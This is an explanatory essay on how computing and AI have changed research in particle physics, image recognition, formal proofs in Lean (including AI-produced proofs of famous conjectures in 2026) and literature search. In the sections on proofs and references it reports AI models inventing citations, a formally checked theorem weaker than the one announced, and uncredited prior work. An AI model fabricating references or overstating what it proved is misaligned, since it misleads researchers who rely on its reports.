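Computers took over an even larger job in particle physics. In the 1950s and 1960s, laboratories photographed the tracks that particles left in tanks of liquid and employed rooms full of people, most of them women, to search the pictures by eye. Today electronic detectors record particle collisions, and computers select within a fraction of a second which ones to keep.

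Some discoveries would have been impossible without computers. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, where roughly one in every three billion collisions produces one. A person looking at pictures of these collisions, one a second, day and night, would take about a century to see a Higgs boson and might not recognise it. Physicists needed many thousands of them to be sure. Computing therefore took the search past a feasibility threshold.

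Yet people still do much of the research. Hall (2025), a comment on Jones's model of research, discusses how computing radically improved key tasks in particle physics. As Jones summarises the comment, the share of important tasks that people perform has remained high, partly because new tools can create new human tasks. Physicists now have to design detectors with millions of parts, decide which data the computers should keep, and work out how faults in the equipment could mimic a new particle. Each of the two teams that announced the Higgs boson listed about 3,000 authors. Such teams name every member on every paper, so the author count is a poor measure of how much each person did, but it is no sign of a shortage of work.

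Computing also did not remove the other main bottleneck, building the accelerator. European governments approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it produced its first collisions in 2009. AI Impacts found no jump in accelerator energy equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Computers thus made some new work in particle physics feasible and took over many old tasks, but the performance of the field's most important instrument did not jump.

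The human share may still fall. A physicist writing on Science 2.0 dates a first AI revolution in the field to 2012, when machine learning began to change how physicists extract information from their data. In 2019, the same physicist founded a group to design experiments with such methods. Others are now building AI agents that do parts of the data analysis.

### Graphics chips and the 2012 image contest

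Machine learning changed quickly around 2012 partly because of a chip made for video games. A graphics processor calculates the colours of many points on a screen at once, so it is good at many simple sums in parallel. Training a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, requires the same kind of arithmetic. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that a graphics processor could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor.

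Three years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to label photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million pictures in five or six days, using two graphics cards of the kind gamers buy. If ordinary processors had been 70 times slower, they would have taken about a year. Researchers had been using similar networks since the 1980s. Besides the graphics cards, the team needed the contest's huge collection of labelled pictures, which dates only from 2009.

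According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the pictures, while no team in the previous two years had got below 25 per cent. The size of the jump depends on the scale:

- On the plain error rate, AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the trend.
- On the logarithm of the error rate, which treats each halving as equal progress, it was 4 years ahead.
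- On one divided by the error rate, it was 6 years ahead.

The best error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2 per cent to about 25.8 per cent. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in one year, about four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, which gives the jump of three years. That trend rests on a single year's progress. If the earlier gain had been one point larger, the jump would have been about two years, and if it had been one point smaller, about six. Even the largest of these three estimates is far below the jumps of a century or more in AI Impacts' survey.

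Other researchers quickly adopted deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* notes that only one or two entries used it in 2012, and that almost everyone used it a year later. By 2015, the best programs made fewer errors than a trained human annotator, whose error rate was 5.1 per cent according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 are deep neural networks, trained on chips designed for the arithmetic such networks use.

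The larger change was in how fast AI developers' use of computing grew. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing used to train leading AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. If performance rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in computing, as it did in chess, the new pace brings that rise every 20 months instead of every five and a half years. Much of the extra computing came from larger budgets, and chips did not start improving three times as fast. AlexNet gave companies a reason to spend the money, because it suggested that networks would keep improving as they grew larger.

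## Proof assistants: when checking became cheap

A mathematical proof fails if any of its steps fails, so other mathematicians have to read it closely before they rely on it. For a long proof, this can take years. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step, but someone first has to write the proof in a formal language the program can read. Computers have checked proofs this way since the late 1960s. The checking was usually quick, but writing a proof for the computer took so long that few mathematicians bothered before AI systems could do the writing.

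### What the program checks

Suppose that p and q are any two statements, and that a mathematician wants to show that "p and q" implies "q and p". In a proof assistant called Lean, the statement and its proof fit on one line:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Everything before the sign := is the statement, in which h is a name for the assumption that p and q are both true. The rest is the proof, which has three steps:

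1. Take the second half of h, which gives q.
2. Take the first half of h, which gives p.
3. Join the two in that order, which gives "q and p".

A small program called the kernel checks each step against a short list of logical rules. If the author had typed h.1 twice, the last step would give "p and p", which is not the stated conclusion, and Lean would reject the proof. Long proofs contain millions of steps like these. Nobody has to trust the author, or any software the author used, because whether a proof is accepted depends only on the kernel's check. The kernel is short enough for experts to examine closely, though it can still contain mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that could have let a false proof through.

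The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks correct but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as properly formed.

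That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since a valid proof of it can pass for a proof of something harder. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

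### Writing proofs by hand

Nicolaas de Bruijn created Automath, an early proof assistant, in 1967. Mizar, Isabelle and Coq were among those that followed (Hariharan, 2026, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*). Some of the best-known projects using proof assistants dealt with proofs that people could not fully check by reading.

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through almost 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians distrusted the proof because it relied on a program. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 with 300 pages of text and a lot of computer code. After four years, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain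 of the proof but could not check all of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check the whole proof.

| Theorem | Proof | Formal proof | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 2005 | Several years, by Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | 11 years, by Hales and about 20 others |
| Clausen and Scholze's theorem on liquid vector spaces | 2019 | 2022 | 19 months, by a group of volunteers |
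| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture | 2023 | 2023 | Three weeks, by about 25 people |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1995 | 2026 | An Anthropic model, in 13 million lines |

The third project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, began because Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was not entirely sure of his proof. He wrote that it might be his most important theorem so far and added, "Better be sure it's correct" (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Within six months, the volunteers had checked the part that worried him most. They also simplified one part of the argument, and Scholze said he came away with a better understanding of why the proof worked.

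The work became faster mainly because mathematicians built up a shared library for Lean, called Mathlib. They started it in 2017, and it now has well over a million lines. Once someone adds a definition or theorem, nobody needs to write it again. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. At the time, the statement was useful mostly for completeness.

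Teams also learned to divide the work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the "blueprint", a map of every statement in a proof and the others it depends on. Volunteers who had never met could each take one statement, because the kernel would catch their mistakes. The work was still slow: in the 2000s, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week.

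Checking alone hardly changed what mathematicians could prove. In every project in the table, people had found the proof before it was formalised. The formal versions removed doubts about Kepler's conjecture and the four-colour theorem, and the Liquid Tensor Experiment improved an argument, but none answered an open question. Since formalising a proof usually took longer than refereeing it, proof assistants slowed most of the research that used them.

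The exceptions came from programs that could also search for proofs. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP settled a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red or blue, three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². Their proof took up 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. These programs could only solve problems that break down into simple algebra or a huge number of cases, and most mathematical problems do not.

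### A proposer and a checker

Language models can attempt almost any problem, but they often write convincing proofs with a mistake somewhere in the middle. Suppose that a model finds a correct proof of a hard theorem once in a thousand attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, but someone then has to pick it out from thousands of wrong ones. If a checker accepts every correct proof and also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, then

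share of accepted proofs that are correct = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × f)

where q is the model's success rate. With q at one in a thousand, a checker that passes 1 per cent of wrong proofs is nearly useless, because only 9 per cent of what it accepts is correct. If it passes one wrong proof in 10,000, the share is 91 per cent. With a proof assistant, f is practically zero. A model that almost always fails can therefore still be useful, as long as attempts are cheap.

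The same check can also train the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted tens of millions of problems in Lean, and training on the proofs the kernel accepted made the system more likely to take similar steps again. People could not have graded that many attempts, and a less reliable program would have rewarded proofs that only looked right. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored as many points as a silver medallist. However, people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while the students had nine hours for all six.

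In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its system Gauss had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks. Volunteers had been working towards it for about 18 months. A month later, the company Harmonic released Aristotle, which writes Lean proofs, and two mathematicians used ChatGPT to write the Lean code for a solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists both in its history.

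By September 2026, an internal Anthropic model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard had been leading a separate project to formalise. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the theorem was the last on a list of 100 that people had been working through for twenty years. Ordinary mathematicians benefited too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers.

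But AI systems did not need Lean to become good at mathematics. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary prose. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems. Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, all within 24 hours and without human help. Much of the improvement since 2024 must have come from better models in general.

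First Proof also showed how much expert time checking takes without a kernel. Thirty experts spent two days grading at most 50 solutions, which is more than one expert-day for each. They also judged the writing and the citations, so only part of that time went to checking correctness. GPT-6 Astra produced its answers for $36, or less than $4 a problem. Checking becomes the bottleneck when a machine can write a proof for a few dollars and a person needs a day to check it.

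### The proofs of autumn 2026

OpenAI ran into this bottleneck on 6 October, when it released 722 mathematics papers. Fewer than half came with Lean code. Mathematicians soon found a sign error that led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Even when a paper had Lean code, its main theorem had not always been checked. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code, and in about 38 of these cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

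The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, finding even a good approximate solution is extremely hard. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards it for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), which her husband published the next day, includes messages in which she called the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. But the paper came with a Lean certificate, so the couple were fairly sure that the theorem was true before either understood why.

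The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows what people still have to do after the kernel has checked a proof. Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that its equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. Showing this is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. According to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), an OpenAI model produced the proof in prose on 9 September, and the formal version was ready on 16 October.

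OpenAI asked five outside experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, to examine the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that the hard question was whether "the theorem proved is the one announced". At first it was not quite, because the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier human work behind the construction, a fault that a kernel cannot detect.

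People understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture much sooner. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed it in 2009 about formulas that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a formula is fairly simple and its output varies, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on the result. The two had already proved that, if this was true, a quantum computer could not answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, adds that most experts already doubted that such speed-ups existed, and that the result does not change how anyone builds quantum computers.

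David Turturean found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, using a research system from the company Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof has a Lean certificate. Four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford then worked through it with help from public AI models. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains it in under thirty pages and relates each of its four main steps to earlier research. The paper is dated 7 November, the day after the news became public.

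The Riemann hypothesis is still unproven. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. If they do, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis would guarantee that a standard formula for their number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

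On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code is 17 million lines long. Alpöge did not publish the prose version, which is more than 250,000 pages long and very hard to read, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). At Wiedijk's rate of a page a week, one person would need about 5,000 years to formalise that many pages by hand.

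Lean's users finished checking the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four tests that Buzzard had proposed the week before:

- The statement was the one already in Mathlib, which experts had examined long before anyone had a proof.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
- Two programs confirmed that the code proved that statement and not an altered version of it.
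- Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) reports that one kernel checked the 61.6-gigabyte proof file in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Claude wrote the faster kernel, which would be worrying if it were the only one. However, that kernel comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and Lean's own kernel and several independent ones agreed with it.

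By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Yang–Mills committee had to work out what its theorem ought to say, but the checkers of this proof did not, because others had already put the statement into Mathlib.

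Other results followed within days. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. The next day, OpenAI proved that the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers needs roughly n to the power 9/4 operations. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2.

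### How large a change

These results crossed a feasibility threshold. In August 2026, after Claude had proved a lesser result about the zeta function, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* told readers that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. A proof of the hypothesis came three months later. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that in between, an AI system had proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line. That result gave some warning, but few people would have known how to use it to predict when the full proof would come.

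It also looks like a level jump. The Clay Institute announced its seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the next 26 years. 新智元 counts two more solved between September and November 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. At the earlier rate, solving two would have taken about fifty years. A rate based on a single success is very unreliable, but hundreds of lesser results from the same period also suggest a jump.

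It is less clear whether this is also a lasting change in the rate. AI systems have been working through questions that people accumulated over more than a century, and some of these may have been easy for machines, though nobody had tested this. The pace could fall once the accessible problems run out, or rise because later proofs can use each new theorem added to a formal library.

Some mathematicians reject the comparison because they don't think a proof that nobody understands is progress. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding, not to pile up theorems. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full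 certainty that it is correct. The second objection was weak even on the day it was made, since referees never provided full certainty either, and the checks completed that day were far stricter than any referee's.

The complaint about understanding is harder to dismiss. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects that reaching human understanding will be arduous. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its own manuscripts as a kind of raw research data. Suppose that mathematics consists of four equally important tasks (choosing a question, finding a proof, checking it and explaining it) and that they limit one another as strongly as in Jones's central case. If machines became infinitely good at finding and checking proofs, mathematics would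 progress only twice as fast.

But a bare verdict can be very useful. Many number theory papers assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation, and their conclusions now hold without that assumption. Gary Miller's fast test for prime numbers, from 1976, is one example. A verdict can also undermine earlier results. In October, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers had relied on it, and their arguments stopped working as soon as Lean confirmed the disproof, whether or not anyone understood it.

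AI can also help explain proofs. Blanc and colleagues used AI models to understand the Aaronson–Ambainis proof in days rather than years. The Riemann proof is thousands of times longer, so the same approach may not succeed there. First Proof's reviewers also found that the AI systems' writing was still generally weak, and they gave negative marks for exposition to a third of even the best system's answers.

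It is also uncertain whether people will remain the only ones who choose the questions. Most of the autumn's famous results answer questions that people had posed, but Anthropic reported that its new result on the zeta function in August was an unintended by-product of someone asking Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is only one case, though, and no proof assistant's kernel can determine which true statements are worth proving.

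Mathematicians have begun to change how they work. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in September that Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put existing mathematics into formal libraries, but warn that rushing it could cause lasting damage. No kernel can check whether a definition is a good one, and if machines write millions of lines that depend on a poor definition, it will be very hard to replace.

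### Sciences without a kernel

Few other sciences have a check that is cheap and almost perfectly reliable. No program can determine whether a molecule cures a disease, and a trial in patients takes years. Suppose an AI system proposes biological hypotheses, one in a thousand of which is true, and an experiment confirms all the true ones but also 5 per cent of the false ones. By the formula above, only about 2 per cent of the confirmed hypotheses are true. A laboratory can repeat the experiment to weed out the false ones, but it has to pay for each repetition, and a flaw in the experiment's design will produce the same error every time.

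Some fields have a check close to a proof assistant's kernel. Programmers can run tests on software, though these catch only the errors someone thought to test for. Forecasters can compare each day's forecast with the weather that follows, and the judges of the protein contest compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental structures. In weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, AI systems learned from decades of past answers and then improved abruptly, without any formal logic. A field can therefore gain a lot from an imperfect check if it is easy to repeat many times. Where each answer requires a clinical trial or a new particle accelerator, AI systems can make many more proposals than anyone can test.

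Even a complete proof covers only the mathematical part of a science. OpenAI's model showed that the equations of Yang–Mills theory make sense, but physicists needed decades of experiments to find out that the strong force obeys equations of this kind.

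## Literature search: when finding became cheap

Scientists have published tens of millions of papers, and nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of them, so a researcher may spend years on a question that somebody has already answered. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that a library may also hold answers that nobody has written down, because half of an answer is in one set of papers, half is in another, and nobody reads both. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

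### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. He was not a physician and worked only from published articles. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes how the argument came together:

1. Articles on Raynaud's disease included a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
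2. Swanson searched for articles on these blood changes whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some of them reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
3. He compared 34 articles on the blood changes and Raynaud's with 25 on fish oil and the blood. As Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019) explain in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, neither group cited or mentioned the other.
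4. He proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

If A is linked to B and B is linked to C, then A may be linked to C. But fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or the thick blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause, so only a trial could settle whether fish oil helps.

Doctors at Albany Medical College soon ran a trial with 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that each patient took either fish oil (12 capsules a day) or olive oil, without knowing which. Patients on fish oil could stand the cold for longer before an attack, but only if they had no other disease causing their Raynaud's. In a letter to a journal, Swanson cited the early results as support for his method.

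The trial supports his hypothesis, though it had only 32 patients. The Albany doctors gave a different reason for expecting a benefit: these oils help blood vessels respond when the blood supply is too low. Someone might well have run the trial without Swanson's paper, in which case his method brought the idea forward by only a year or two.

Swanson used the same approach to link magnesium with migraine. Later experiments supported that link too, although trials in patients have given mixed results.

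### Too many connections

Computer scientists then tried to automate the method, and Thilakaratne and colleagues reviewed 176 papers on these systems. None of their discoveries has become as well known as Swanson's first one. The main difficulty is the number of candidates. If each concept in medicine has links to a hundred others, a two-step chain from Raynaud's disease can lead to 10,000 concepts, most of them useless.

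The program therefore has to rank them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested two ranking methods on Swanson's cases. The better one put fish oil 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's disease and magnesium 166th for migraine. A researcher who spent one working day on each candidate would have taken about four years to reach fish oil. The paper warns against treating this as a simple failure, because Swanson did not start from the disease alone. He had both ends of the chain in mind, which made his search much easier.

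Many systems rank candidates by how closely they resemble the starting concept. Thilakaratne and colleagues note that this favours small steps over surprising ones. Automating Swanson's method reduced the effort of finding hypotheses, which was already the easier part of his work, but each hypothesis still needs an experiment or a trial.

### What online journals did to citations

In the 1990s and 2000s, publishers put their journals online, and scientists could search millions of articles from their desks. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) found that scientists cited a narrower range of work as more journal issues went online, although one might expect easier searching to widen it. They cited newer articles, cited fewer different articles and journals, and concentrated their citations on a smaller number of them. Evans used a database of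 34 million articles to compare citations from 1945 to 2005 with records of which journal issues were available online between 1998 and 2005.

Evans's explanation was that people leafing through a printed volume come across articles they were not looking for, while people online search for a topic and follow links, which quickly lead them to whatever others are already citing. Searching online is more efficient, but Evans warned that scientists might reach a consensus too early and lose track of ideas outside it.

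The psychologist Stevan Harnad offered a more cheerful explanation in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?* (Harnad, 2008). He suggested that scientists had once cited whatever their library held, and that with everything available, they could choose the best and most relevant work. Evans's data fit this explanation about as well as his own, because citation counts don't show whether scientists cited a paper out of good judgement or conformity.

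Others disputed the trend itself. Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault found in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009) that citations were becoming more spread out. Alex Verstak and colleagues at Google reported in *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014) that 36 per cent of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28 per cent in 1990. Both studies measured trends across science as a whole, whereas Evans estimated the effect of going online. His result and theirs could both be right if something else was spreading citations out faster than online access was concentrating them, but then the effect of online access was too weak to show up in the totals.

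Citations are also a poor guide to what people read. The Wilson Quarterly's *Virtually Invisible* describes a Cornell University study in which free access to an article did not increase its citations, although many more people read it.

### The burden of knowledge

Search should become more valuable as knowledge accumulates. Benjamin Jones, the economist who built the model of research bottlenecks, also describes a "burden of knowledge". Each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything new, so people train for longer, specialise more narrowly or work in larger teams. According to *And the great gears begin to turn*, half of all pioneering contributions now come after age 40. This burden may be one reason for the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

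Dividing science into narrower specialties creates more gaps of the kind Swanson found. A hundred specialties form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the number of specialties roughly quadruples the number of pairs in which each specialty could hold half of an answer. An ordinary search engine helps only a little, because researchers in another field may use different words for the same thing, and a newcomer who finds the right paper may not understand it.

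### Ten lost solutions

Language models are much better at both tasks. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős. At the end of October 2025, it listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open. "Open" meant little more than that at least one mathematician had searched online for a published solution and found none.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 every open problem and told it to search for a solution anyway. They describe the results in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more, and they never saw it invent a reference. Several of these solutions would have been very hard to find with keywords:

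- Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems, which about 700 later papers cite. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot.
- A 1984 paper solves problem 515 without mentioning Erdős or the problem. It proves a more general theorem in different terms.
- The solution to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a paper from 1961. It depends on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.
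- For problem 750, the paper that GPT-5 found proves something slightly different. GPT-5 supplied the short missing step, which gave a partial result.

A failed search is also useful. Bloom and others began recording on the website which language model searches had found nothing. This makes it less likely that someone will spend months on a solved problem. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on a problem before finding the solution in a paper with the unhelpful title *On a problem of P. Erdős*.

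### Finding and solving

OpenAI's first announcement of these results went badly. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, posted on 12 October 2025 that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it twenty years earlier. Within days Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post, according to Futurism's *Do the Math*.

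Some critics were then too harsh on the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", but Sawhney and Sellke had asked it for published solutions, and it had given them references.

In other cases even the users could not tell whether the model had found an existing solution or worked out a new one. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it produced an elegant proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof almost three years earlier. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation what was known about the question, it named Alon's paper.

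Google DeepMind ran into this problem on a larger scale. In December 2025, its researchers gave 700 open Erdős problems to Aletheia, a system built on the Gemini model. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

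| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misread or faulty version of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

The longest and hardest step was checking whether the correct answers were already in print and whether they addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The count of new solutions fell from nine to four as people found earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. One was a variant of an exercise from a 2012 test for the Chinese Olympiad team.

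By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, mostly through literature search, as Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*. This suggests, very roughly, that a tenth of the problems listed as open already had a published answer. AI systems have since gone beyond search and proved famous conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) names three Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, whose AI solutions were not simply variations on known techniques.

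### How far to trust the references

A language model that writes references from memory is much less reliable than one that looks papers up. Akari Asai and colleagues measured the difference in *OpenScholar* (2024). On its own, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, invented 78 to 90 per cent of the papers it cited. OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers and answers from what it finds, cited about as accurately as human experts. Scientists preferred answers from its smaller version to expert-written ones 51 per cent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the comparison explains how GPT-5 could find obscure papers reliably while other people's chatbots invented references.

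Those invented references are now getting into the literature. ChatAI summarises a Columbia University study of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* reports that another team, including the physicist Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted in 2025 on four preprint servers, where scientists share papers before others have reviewed them. One paper in 277 is a small share, but each fake reference wastes the time of anyone who tries to follow it up.

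### More papers on fewer topics

Evans studied narrowing again with Qianyue Hao and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), which examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics, and later papers that cited the same AI work were less connected to each other.

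*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that these are correlations. Productive scientists may simply be quicker to take up new tools. The data also go back to decades before chatbots, so much of the AI in the study is machine learning for analysing data, which works best on topics with plenty of data. The narrowing may therefore have little to do with search.

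There is some evidence that AI search has the opposite effect. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025) that it led people to more varied earlier work, and that scientists who wrote with language models posted more papers. A model that can identify a forgotten paper from 1961 as relevant does not depend on links from popular papers the way Evans's online readers did.

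Even if the topics stay varied, more papers need not mean more progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox" in which the number of papers has grown exponentially but breakthroughs have not kept up. They argue that universities and funders reward scientists for publishing a lot, so scientists will use AI to write more papers even if a shortage of papers isn't what holds science back. AI could also slow science down if people use it without understanding it. In an earlier review of research that used machine learning, they identified more than 600 papers affected by errors.

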